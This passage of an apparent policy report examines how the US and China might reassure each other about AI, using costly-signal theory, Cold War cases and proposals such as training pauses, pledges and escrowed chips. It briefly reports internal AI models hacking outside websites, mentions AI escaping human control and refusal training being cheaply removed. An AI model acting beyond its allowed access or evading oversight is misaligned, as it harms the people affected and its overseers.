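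Prior beliefs may help explain why the same act reassures some people and not others. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) argue in *The Price of Peace* that people tend to accept signals that fit their view of the world and dismiss those that don't. In Kydd's model, by contrast, all players draw the same conclusion from the same move. If Kertzer and colleagues are right, the officials a rival most needs to reassure, those already convinced that it is expansionist, will find a reason to discount its restraint.

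In a 2,324-person experiment about a hypothetical easing of tension in the South China Sea, Americans supported de-escalation less when China's cooperation was irregular or declined over time. A pause in AI development that later lapsed might have a similar effect, even if the government had meant to continue it.

### Opinion on a rival's AI

Surveys about AI competition have mostly covered who is ahead and what governments should do, topics only indirectly related to how people read a rival's intentions. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults which country was more advanced in AI. According to the journalists Seth and Quaggin, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent were unsure. Tests generally show American models some months ahead, so many Americans are wrong about something much easier to check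 than a rival's aims. People who believe their country is behind may also be less willing to let it slow down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public appears to regard winning the race as a top national priority.

An older survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether arguments about an AI arms race could change Americans' minds. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read one saying that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. None of the articles changed support for cooperation with China much.

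Among the same respondents, support for cooperation was almost unrelated to support for military investment, and 29 percent of those who favored cooperating with China also favored investing more in military AI. A Chinese analyst could not easily infer American intentions from these answers. People who want safety and are hedging against a rival would be expected to answer this way, but the same answers would also give political cover to a government that wanted to negotiate while it built up its forces.

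There is less evidence from China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents may prefer national regulation because they distrust other countries or because they have confidence in their own government, so their preference is weak evidence of how they would respond to American restraint.

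General attitudes suggest that trust between the United States and China is low. *Threat and Opportunity*, a report on Chinese public opinion, found that most respondents saw the United States as a threat to national security. Their average warmth toward it was 34 out of 100 in the survey that ended in January 2026. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025, and found that American uncertainty about China's intentions had steadily given way to a conviction that China was a competitor or wanted to overturn the existing order. These findings can't be converted into the probabilities that Kydd's model requires, but they probably best match the lowest-trust game that the Purdue students played, in which most pairs of security-seeking players ended up racing.

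## Historical cases: reassurance that worked, failed or was misread

In the laboratory, researchers knew which players were security-seeking because they had assigned the payoffs. Nobody can know a government's motives in this way, but the Cold War left a large record of rivals trying to reassure each other, with far higher stakes than in the experiments. It includes Soviet troop cuts under Nikita Khrushchev, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s, and the nuclear reductions that both sides announced in 1991.

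Four cases cannot settle much, especially when all of them involve the same two countries and scholars study them partly because they are famous. Hindsight also distorts them. Historians know that Gorbachev later gave up control of Eastern Europe, so his earlier steps look more convincing now than they could have to a careful analyst in 1987.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1955–1960

Between 1955 and 1960 the Soviet Union announced four reductions in its armed forces without demanding anything in return. By the logic of costly signals, Washington should have noticed, because the West feared the Red Army most for its size and a state planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep its soldiers. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) uses American archives to trace how officials read these cuts.

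| Announced | Size of cut | Main reading in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 | Nobody could tell what total it came from |
| May 1956 | 1.2 million | Economic necessity, and a copy of American modernization |
| January 1958 | 300,000 | A campaign to make the West relax |
| January 1960 | 1.2 million | A real cut, by a leader who put his faith in missiles |

In 1956 American officials did not know how many soldiers the Soviet Union had. The Soviet government would not tell them, so they could not rule out that it was presenting old postwar demobilization as a new concession. Their doubts were reasonable, because Khrushchev later put the 1955 total at 5.763 million, while Soviet documents now public give an authorized strength of 4.8 million.

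Even officials who accepted that the cut might be real found reasons to discount it. President Eisenhower thought the Soviets were only imitating his own "New Look" policy, which relied more on nuclear weapons and less on troops. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles believed that the Soviet economy was struggling under its defense budget and needed the workers, and that Khrushchev hoped to undermine West German rearmament. He added that trained men could quickly pick up their weapons again. Intelligence analysts expected the remaining forces to become more effective on a nuclear battlefield.

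Bowen judges that they misread the signal. Soviet labor shortages were real but not severe enough to force such a cut, and Khrushchev sincerely wanted better relations. But he also sent other signals. Within months of the announcement, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary and Khrushchev made nuclear threats over the Suez crisis.

The 1960 cut was harder to dismiss. It would remove a third of the army, including 250,000 officers, and leave about 2.4 million people in uniform. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council*, CIA director Allen Dulles observed that this was lower than the minimum Moscow had suggested in 1956. It was also lower than the minimum of 2.5 million that an American disarmament study had just recommended for US forces.

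Bowen thinks that officials believe a reassuring step when the leader who takes it defies people who could bring him down. The Soviet military had helped Khrushchev survive an attempted coup in 1957, and now he was dismissing officers and abolishing a quarter of a million of their posts. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records that he told the American ambassador he had needed all his authority to persuade the generals. Any leader can claim to have trouble with his generals, so the remark was less credible than the cuts themselves, which risked turning the military against him.

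Washington believed the cut was real but did not change its mind about Soviet aims. Allen Dulles concluded that Khrushchev trusted missiles to protect the Soviet Union and did not plan a general war. He also thought the cut made economic sense, and Time's *Russia with Epaulets Off* took the same view. The administration barely discussed an American reduction in return and soon turned its attention back to Soviet missiles. Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev* recounts that Khrushchev suspended the cuts in July 1961 and said the Western buildup over Berlin had compelled him to.

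The skeptics were partly right about Khrushchev's motives. In 1958 the U.S. Department of State described the third cut as part of a campaign to encourage Western governments to slow their military preparations. The following year, Khrushchev told his colleagues that another cut would weaken the arguments of "aggressive, militarist circles" in the West. But a leader seeking security would want his rivals to slow down as much as an expansionist would, so the skeptics could not have told from this aim which kind of leader he was.

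#### Why a safe step reveals little

Khrushchev felt able to cut his army because he believed nuclear missiles would deter any attack, although he had only four intercontinental missiles ready for use. If he was right, the cuts exposed the Soviet Union to less danger than their size suggested, and an expansionist leader who shared his belief could have made the same cuts.

Evan Braden Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* uses Khrushchev's cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies to illustrate why reassurance is difficult. To show that its motives are benign, a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to a possible aggressor. Montgomery argues that this remains true when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and work better, although defensive realists had hoped that states could then avoid it. Even aggressive states have reason to buy defensive weapons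 in those conditions, so buying them proves little, and a benign state must make much larger concessions to stand out. If attack has the advantage instead, a state that gives up its offensive weapons is left with inferior ones.

Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither kind has the advantage. AI does not meet the first condition. If Montgomery is right, a government trying to prove its good intentions by restricting its own AI would have to accept some danger.

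An announced cut in AI training would also have the problem of 1956, because a rival without a trusted count of the country's chips could not tell a real cut from a correction to the records. The government would need to establish that count before announcing the cut, even though the figures might expose the country's weaknesses.

### The renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. A few months later he extended the policy to toxins. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

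The United States gave up a working arsenal of biological weapons, but Nixon's advisers doubted that these had much military value for a country that could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries might come to see biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. An expansionist United States could have given them up for the same reasons, so the renunciation was weak evidence of American aims even though it was sincere.

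The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose institutes did legitimate medical research as well as weapons work. Ken Alibek, a senior official there who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their program better.

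Alibek's memoir is the best-known evidence of this disbelief, but it has limits. He joined the Soviet program in 1975, so he could describe what his colleagues thought by then but not how Soviet leaders had reacted in 1969. The Soviet program was also decades older than Nixon's announcement, and the scientists and officers who wanted money for it had a strong reason to insist that the Americans were cheating. They may have believed this because it suited them. Alibek recounts that he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in 1991 and saw that the American program had ended, but that his superiors still wanted a report that it was active.

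In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American officials suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

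The same laboratories could make vaccines or weapons, so Soviet officials could suspect that an honest renunciation hid a weapons program, and outsiders could mistake a hidden program for legitimate research. A government that renounced offensive military AI but kept its defensive research would create the same confusion, because its rival would see the same engineers using the same data centers before and after the announcement.

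### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987–1989

Gorbachev gave up much more than Khrushchev had. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each side let in the other's inspectors. In February 1988 Gorbachev publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. That December he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe the next year, he did not use the Soviet troops stationed there to save them. Kydd's 2005 book treats Gorbachev's conduct as a case of reassurance through costly signals.

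The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested that idea in the 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The article compares how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three periods, including Ronald Reagan's second term. Gorbachev's costly signals persuaded some Americans but not others, which contradicts the idea that such signals persuade everyone who sees them.

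#### What persuaded Reagan

In early 1987, Reagan still thought Soviet aims were expansionist. Gorbachev had made many proposals in the previous two years, but none had required him to give up much. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider when Gorbachev accepted American terms for the INF Treaty, which required far larger Soviet cuts than American ones.

Two developments in the spring of 1988 convinced them. Soviet troops started leaving Afghanistan, which broke with Moscow's practice of never abandoning a communist ally. Gorbachev also proposed reforms at home, including competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and an independent judiciary. After visiting Moscow at the end of May, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

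Reagan also gave weight to Gorbachev's charm and small concessions, though an expansionist leader could easily have offered both. He had met Gorbachev at four summits, liked him and came to call him a friend. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders pay special attention to such vivid, personal evidence and neglect drier facts, such as weapons counts, even when these are reliable.

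Reagan changed his mind six months before Gorbachev announced troop cuts at the United Nations and more than a year before the Soviet Union showed restraint in Eastern Europe, so neither can explain the change.

#### Who remained unconvinced

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until late 1987, saw the same events but did not change his view. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty it wanted, but that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs". Weinberger had been more suspicious than Reagan from the start and had spent less time with Soviet leaders. Yarhi-Milo finds that Weinberger treated costly signals as irrelevant, which no player in Kydd's model would do.

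Hostile acts produced similar disagreements. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter concluded that the Soviets could not be trusted. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought their motive was mainly defensive.

American intelligence agencies judged Gorbachev largely by Soviet weapons. They overestimated Soviet forces, believed Moscow was still modernizing them, and thought the INF Treaty did not reduce its ability to fight a nuclear war. They concluded that Gorbachev wanted a pause to rebuild the economy so it could support a strong military later. Yarhi-Milo dates their first revision of this view to mid-1989, a year after Reagan revised his. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, the agencies still warned of a possible unprovoked Soviet attack on Western Europe.

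Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence agencies rely on the expertise they have. They put most of their effort into tracking an adversary's forces, which they can count and follow over the years, so they also use those counts to judge its aims. This helps explain why they responded slowly to the UN speech. American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, when the withdrawals were well under way. By then analysts could compare the tanks and divisions that had left with the numbers Gorbachev had promised, and they expected a large fall in Soviet offensive power in Eastern Europe.

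According to Bowen, senior officials recognized the 1988 troop cuts as a sincere attempt at reassurance. They held back because they feared that Gorbachev had taken too great a political risk, and that hard-liners might overthrow him and reverse his policies. The domestic political risk that made the signal more believable also made it less certain that his policies would last, which is an example of Patell and Guest's type shift problem.

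Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe partly eased that fear, because a successor could not easily have regained the control Gorbachev gave up. President George H. W. Bush began his term in January 1989 with a cautious review of policy toward Moscow, but by December he was meeting Gorbachev as a partner. The timing suggests that restraint in Eastern Europe mattered, but the troop withdrawals were also proceeding that year, and their effects are hard to separate.

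#### Conviction or weakness

The Soviet Union may have made these concessions because it could no longer afford the Cold War. Snyder (1988) attributed the new Soviet foreign policy to the need for economic reform and to the interests of the intelligentsia, Gorbachev's main political supporters. If poverty forced the cuts, an expansionist leader might have made many of them too. The intelligence agencies suspected roughly this of Gorbachev, and Yoder's warning about states that behave well while they are weak would apply to the Soviet Union under Gorbachev.

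Economic weakness explains some of Gorbachev's steps better than others. Cutting forces and leaving an expensive war save money, but secret ballots do not, although they may have helped him against opponents within the party. A leader who meant to resume expansion after a pause would also have had good reason to hold on to Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union broke up before it could recover and show how it would then behave, so the economic explanation remains possible. Yarhi-Milo examines how Reagan and Weinberger each reached his view of Soviet intentions, but does not try to settle which of them was right.

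Little of Reagan's evidence about Soviet intentions concerned the arms race itself, which may be the most useful fact about this case for AI. He learned more from Afghanistan and Soviet domestic politics than from missile counts. Governments that cannot see what a rival is doing with its models may also have to judge it by its conduct elsewhere. The risk is that a state can be accommodating on one issue and ambitious on another.

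### The reciprocal nuclear reductions of 1991

On September 27, 1991, a month after hard-liners failed to overthrow Gorbachev, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to respond in kind but did not wait for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Yeltsin announced further reductions in January 1992.

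This exchange was much faster than arms control treaties, which had often taken years to negotiate. It resembles Kydd's game, but each side had reasons to make cuts even if the other did not. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, and many of the American short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a plausible target. The Soviet government was losing control over republics where it stored warheads, and both governments feared that unauthorized people would get hold of some. An expansionist government would have shared that fear, so the cuts revealed little about what either side wanted, though they did make both countries safer.

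The exchange was not an independent success for reassurance either, because Bush made his offer to a government that had already signed the INF Treaty and given up control of Eastern Europe. He would have been much less likely to make the same offer to the Soviet Union of 1985.

Both leaders announced their promises publicly, but the two governments agreed on no inspections, so it is less certain what each side did. Moscow had brought its tactical warheads back to Russia from the other republics by mid-1992, but outsiders never had a reliable count of how many it owned or dismantled. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its pledges, and without inspections neither government could prove its case.

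A dangerous AI model that thieves could copy would pose a similar threat to Washington and Beijing. Each could guard its own models more closely and announce this without trusting the other, because the added security would make it safer even if the other did nothing. For the same reason, neither could treat the other's precautions as proof of good intentions.

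## Studies of possible signals: unilateral restraint and binding commitments

Researchers have proposed many ways for a government to reassure a rival about AI, but governments have tried few of them. The formal models and the Cold War cases suggest five questions to ask about each proposal.

1. What would the step cost a security-seeking state? If the cost is too high, even a benign government will refuse.
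2. What would it cost an expansionist state? If such a state could also afford it, the step reveals little about aims.
3. Could a state fake it? The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own program.
4. Could a state reverse it? Khrushchev suspended his troop cuts about 18 months after announcing the last of them.
5. Would the rival notice? In 1956 American officials could not tell whether the Soviet troop cut was real.

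An expansionist state gives up little by taking a step that is easy to fake or reverse, even if the step looks expensive. A step can also be useful without revealing a state's intentions, as when a penalty is large enough to restrain expansionist and non-expansionist states alike. Officials can't easily judge from inside their own government how a rival will interpret a step. CSET suggests that they try out signals in tabletop exercises and discuss them with competitor nations.

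### Pausing or capping training runs

Suppose American models lead Chinese ones by eight months. If Washington ordered a three-month pause on large training runs and China kept going, the lead would shrink to about five months, or to a little more if China's progress depended partly on copying American models. If Beijing ordered the pause instead, the lead would grow to about 11 months.

| Question | Pause by the leader | Pause by the follower |
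|---|---|---|
| Cost to a security-seeking state | A smaller lead over a rival that may be hostile | A longer wait to catch up |
| Cost to an expansionist state | Small if it stays ahead, large if the rival would overtake it | Small if it is far behind, large if it was about to overtake |
| Easy to fake? | Yes, by training in secret | Yes, by training in secret |
| Easy to reverse? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the rival notice? | Perhaps not for months, as models trained earlier would keep appearing | Perhaps, but it might blame a shortage of chips |

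An expansionist leader could accept the three-month pause, because it would still be five months ahead. It would refuse an eight-month pause, which would erase its lead, but a security-seeking leader would also hesitate to give up its whole lead to a rival it did not trust. As in Kydd's game, a convincing pause would have to be long enough that an expansionist leader would refuse it and short enough that a security-seeking leader would accept it.

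A follower has no lead to give up. If it is unlikely to catch up, it loses little by pausing, even if it is expansionist, and it gains a good deal if the leader relaxes in response. The leader might also think that the follower had no choice but to pause, much as John Foster Dulles attributed Soviet troop cuts to a need for workers. The leader worries most about what the follower would do after catching up, and a pause today is weak evidence of that.

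Either government could end such a pause overnight, because its chips, engineers and data would still be in place. If Washington could spot Chinese cheating within two weeks and resume training the next day, it would risk two weeks of an eight-month lead, or about 6 percent. That is far below the 40 percent needed to deter copying in the earlier example with 50 percent trust. A pausing country could also keep building data centers and improving its training methods, then make up some of the lost time. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in 2026 after internal models hacked outside websites, but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

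A pause that is easy to end is safer for a security-seeking government to begin. To reveal more about its intentions, the government would have to accept some risk by making the pause harder to end, for instance by passing a law that only another vote could repeal or by moving chips out of its own reach.

A cap on the computation used in any single training run restrains only a state that would otherwise have exceeded it. If the cap were above the largest Chinese run but below the largest American one, China could accept it without giving anything up immediately. Developers also keep learning to get more from the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit dangerous AI research as well as the scale of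 training. Because the parties do not trust each other, the agreement would rely on inspection to provide the reassurance that a unilateral pause tries to provide by example.

### Pledges about nuclear forces and national survival

A government could promise never to use AI to disable a rival's nuclear forces or threaten its survival. A security-seeking state would give up nothing by making this promise. An expansionist state would face consequences only after breaking it, by which time it might be too powerful to care. The rival might not learn of a breach until an attack began. It would also struggle to recognize preparations, because software that finds submarines in sensor data would help a navy protect its own ships as well as hunt the rival's missile submarines.

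Such promises also weaken over time. Yoder cites Fearon's observation that long-term commitments are tied less closely to a particular leader than promises made in a crisis. A president who threatens war this week will be blamed personally for backing down, but a successor who abandons a 10-year-old pledge can say that circumstances have changed.

Patell and Guest still see some value in diplomatic assurances. If American officials emphasized the same peaceful aims for years, foreign governments might gradually become a little more inclined to believe them. Through regular talks, the officials would also learn whether rivals believed them, which they might otherwise find out too late. Since each new administration would have to renew the assurances or visibly stop giving them, rivals would get some warning of a change in aims.

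In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr suggests a different pledge, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He was responding to a proposal that great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Mazarr thinks such threats would be hard to believe and would make both sides dangerously jumpy. The follower would give up more than the leader by making this promise, because a leader that expects to win has little reason to attack, while a follower that fears domination would be giving up what may be its last means of preventing it. Mazarr accepts that such promises would not be enough on their own and regards them as a base for further measures.

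### Limits on military use

Rivals can notice when a government refuses to limit its military AI. The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports that in March 2026 China's defense ministry criticized the American military's "unrestricted application" of AI and warned of a future like that in the *Terminator* films. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. A government that feared China might want free use of AI as much as one that wanted to dominate China, so the Pentagon's action does not establish American aims. The ministry's complaint is no better evidence of China's aims, because a Chinese government with either motive would have had reason to make it.

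Limits that a government accepts are harder for rivals to see, and the government can quickly lift them. The limits that governments accept most readily may also reveal the least about their intentions. For example, a rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons would suit even an expansionist government, which would want to keep control of its arsenal.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States adopt a policy against first strikes, meaning nuclear or non-nuclear attacks intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The president could do this through a national security memorandum, but a later president could withdraw it just as easily. Patell and Guest also consider revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but this could alarm rivals by hinting at new capabilities, as could new rules for secret AI weapons.

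### Writing restraint into models and law

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean not using overwhelming power to threaten other countries' survival. This does not require the United States to slow down, so a leader would give up less by adopting their measures than by pausing.

American developers could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter. The government could then adopt public procedures for changing the specifications, audit any removal of the principle and restrict access to models that lacked it. An official who wanted to use AI to threaten another country's survival would have to get around these procedures, and more people would know about the attempt.

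A state could adopt this measure with little sacrifice whether its intentions were benign or hostile, and the measure would be easy to fake. Developers cannot yet make models follow a specification reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model's internal parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. To be sure of American restraint, China would need to confirm that every powerful model it knew about had the safeguard and that the United States had no secret models.

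Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that would make it impossible, or nearly so, for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. If every American model always refused to help with an attack that threatened their survival, rivals would no longer need to guess at American intentions. But a model that refused to help with an attack might still invent a technology that made one possible, or help build a successor that would not refuse. Developers might try to make each model pass the refusal on to the next, but this would deliberately make AI systems' goals hard to change, and developers may need to change those goals to prevent accidents. A permanent rule could also lock in a bad principle.

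Another of their proposals would give Congress more control over first strikes. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities without approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Presidents have interpreted these limits narrowly. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear program in 2025.

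The wording of a new law would therefore matter. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action is another loophole, because a president can limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, or give none and explain the delay later "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline and informing more committees.

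A law of this kind does better on the test than a pledge. Foreign governments could read it, and a later president could not repeal it alone. A security-seeking president would lose little by consulting Congress before striking first, while an expansionist one would risk exposure and delay. The protection would still depend on the president obeying the law and on Congress objecting, and Congress might not object if the attack seemed likely to succeed. None of the bills that Patell and Guest mention has passed. Beijing could not easily respond with a similar law, because China's legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party.

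### Chips held in escrow

An escrow would let a party outside the United States impose a penalty. Suppose the United States sent AI chips worth $100 billion to a neutral country, which would seize or destroy them if the United States used AI to threaten another country's survival. The neutral country could count the chips and announce any withdrawal, so the United States could not easily fake the deposit or secretly reverse it. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with this arrangement.

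One problem is when to return the deposited chips. If the host gave them back after 10 years, an expansionist government could behave well for 10 years, collect them and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest leaving the chips abroad permanently while letting the United States use them remotely. Another option is to return them some years after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

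Remote use makes the deposit acceptable to a security-seeking government, but it also helps an expansionist one. The United States could train its most powerful model on the deposited chips and then copy the model to data centers at home. Losing the chips would then hurt much less, unless the United States still needed them to run the model on a large scale.

The second problem is the size of the deposit. If American leaders valued dominance at $1 trillion, the threat of losing $100 billion would not stop them, but Congress would be unlikely to send 10 times as much abroad. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If they lost a third of their value each year, a $100 billion deposit would be worth about $30 billion after three years, while advances in AI might make dominance more valuable. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, and possibly pledging things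 that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

Finally, a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on a rival, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at once. That would be harder than striking one country, but the host would need to recognize the attack quickly and stand up to American threats.

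### Automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider building the penalty into American systems. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. They liken this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result. States can therefore disagree about whether a penalty has taken effect, even when it is automatic.

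A switch in a data center would avoid that argument but would depend on its sensors. A rival might feed them false evidence of an American attack and shut down the data centers just before launching its own attack. Weapons that stayed locked until an enemy attacked would have the opposite weakness, because their owner could fake an enemy attack to unlock them. Simpler rules are harder to cheat. For example, a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its location, which is much easier than detecting who started a war. The rival would still have to check that the United States had no missiles without this feature.

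Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today. They expect that any single measure would probably not be enough, and that a government would have to combine several.

### The fear of losing the lead

The most common objection to restraint is that it would give the lead to a rival that may be expansionist. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In June he had said that the biggest American risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies also fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. China's foreign ministry has also pushed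 back against American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

The objection is sound against a long unilateral pause when trust is low, since the threshold model leads to the same conclusion. It is much weaker against limits on use, because a law about first strikes or a clause in a model specification would leave American companies free to train whatever they liked. RAND has modeled the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the benefits of moving first and the risks, and Bessent's remark covers only the benefits. It also leaves open whether the United States would pause if China did. A security-seeking government could sincerely claim that the Chinese won't pause, but an expansionist one could make the same claim as an excuse.

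#### Small reciprocal steps

The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests presenting a phased slowdown as a reciprocal arms control measure. Two governments might delay new models by two weeks, then four, then eight, each continuing only if the other had done the same. A state whose rival cheated would lose only the time given up in the current step.

Small steps limit the damage from misplaced trust, but an expansionist state would match them if it expected a far larger prize later. Whether there is such a prize depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces sudden and total defeat. In that case, later steps need not be much larger than earlier ones, and a series of them could build trust. The Center for American Progress warns that AI systems able to improve themselves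 could soon speed up development beyond effective human oversight. If so, there may not be enough time for small steps, and an expansionist state would have good reason to match any that were taken while it waited for the larger prize.

#### Conditional offers

A government could also offer to pause only if its rival did. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes this point through an imaginary debate. The opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, and the supporter keeps explaining that both countries would slow the training of new models, under monitoring, while people continued to use existing ones.

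In the first threshold example, an expansionist state gets 3 if both sides show restraint and 2 if both race. It would accept a mutual pause even if inspectors made cheating impossible, so its acceptance would not show that it was benign. The pause would still work because each side would rely on the inspectors, not on the other's good intentions. Without reliable inspection, the expansionist state would accept and then cheat.

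An expansionist leader that expects to win the race would rather race on to dominance than settle for a mutual pause, so a serious offer to pause is better evidence of benign aims when it comes from the leader than when it comes from the follower. The offer has to be one the rival might accept, because any government can safely propose a pause on terms it knows the other will reject.

#### Restraint where the risk is shared

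Some steps would help the country that took them even if its rival did nothing. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI systems under human control. It sees possible benefits for the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American research, making a Chinese model less likely to escape control and harm Americans. Similarly, Mazarr suggests cooperating against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

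Such steps largely avoid the objection that restraint would give up a country's lead, but they reveal little about a government's intentions, because even an expansionist government wants to prevent rogue AI and bioterrorism. They may still carry some competitive disadvantage. The Center for American Progress argues that better control techniques give no country a long-term advantage, but an army would also find a controllable model more useful than an unreliable one.

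#### Making a mistake survivable

Two proposals would reduce the damage from trusting the wrong rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr combines reassurance with dispersed and hardened data centers, much stronger cybersecurity, better intelligence about Chinese AI, and enough investment to avoid surrendering a significant lead.

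In the threshold model, resilience raises the payoff of a state that holds back while its rival races. If better defenses improved that payoff from −7 to 1, the trust threshold would fall from 90 to 50 percent. A more resilient state can therefore take larger risks for cooperation.

Resilience does not reassure a rival by itself, because an expansionist state would also want to survive retaliation. It can even hinder reassurance, because a government that hides and disperses its data centers to protect them from attack also makes them harder for inspectors to count.

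Lonergan and Jensen, in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, question how much losing the lead in AI would matter. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, and that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine that security. A government that accepted this would have a low trust threshold. By "restraint", however, they mean fewer military commitments abroad, and they want more investment in AI and lighter regulation at home. They also suggest that AI could replace many soldiers and allow a smaller defense budget. Washington discounted Khrushchev's troop cuts in 1960 because he was relying on missiles instead, and Beijing might discount American cuts that rely on AI for the same reason.

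## Studies of possible signals: transparency about training runs and shared evaluations

A government that limits its AI still has to convince its rival that it has done so. It could report on its training runs or share *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. This might reassure the rival, but it might also help the rival copy, steal or attack what it sees.

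### What a training run tells a rival

Outsiders learn little about how developers test most models for safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies had published safety results for 31 of these models, but only nine of the 31 had results by their launch date. The companies may have tested other models privately.

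A government could tell its rival far more than this about each large training run, but most of the information would concern its capabilities.

| What the government discloses | What the rival learns about capability | What the rival learns about intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Roughly how strong the model could be | Little, unless the two sides have agreed on a cap |
| Site | Where the chips are | Something, because a known site is easier to attack |
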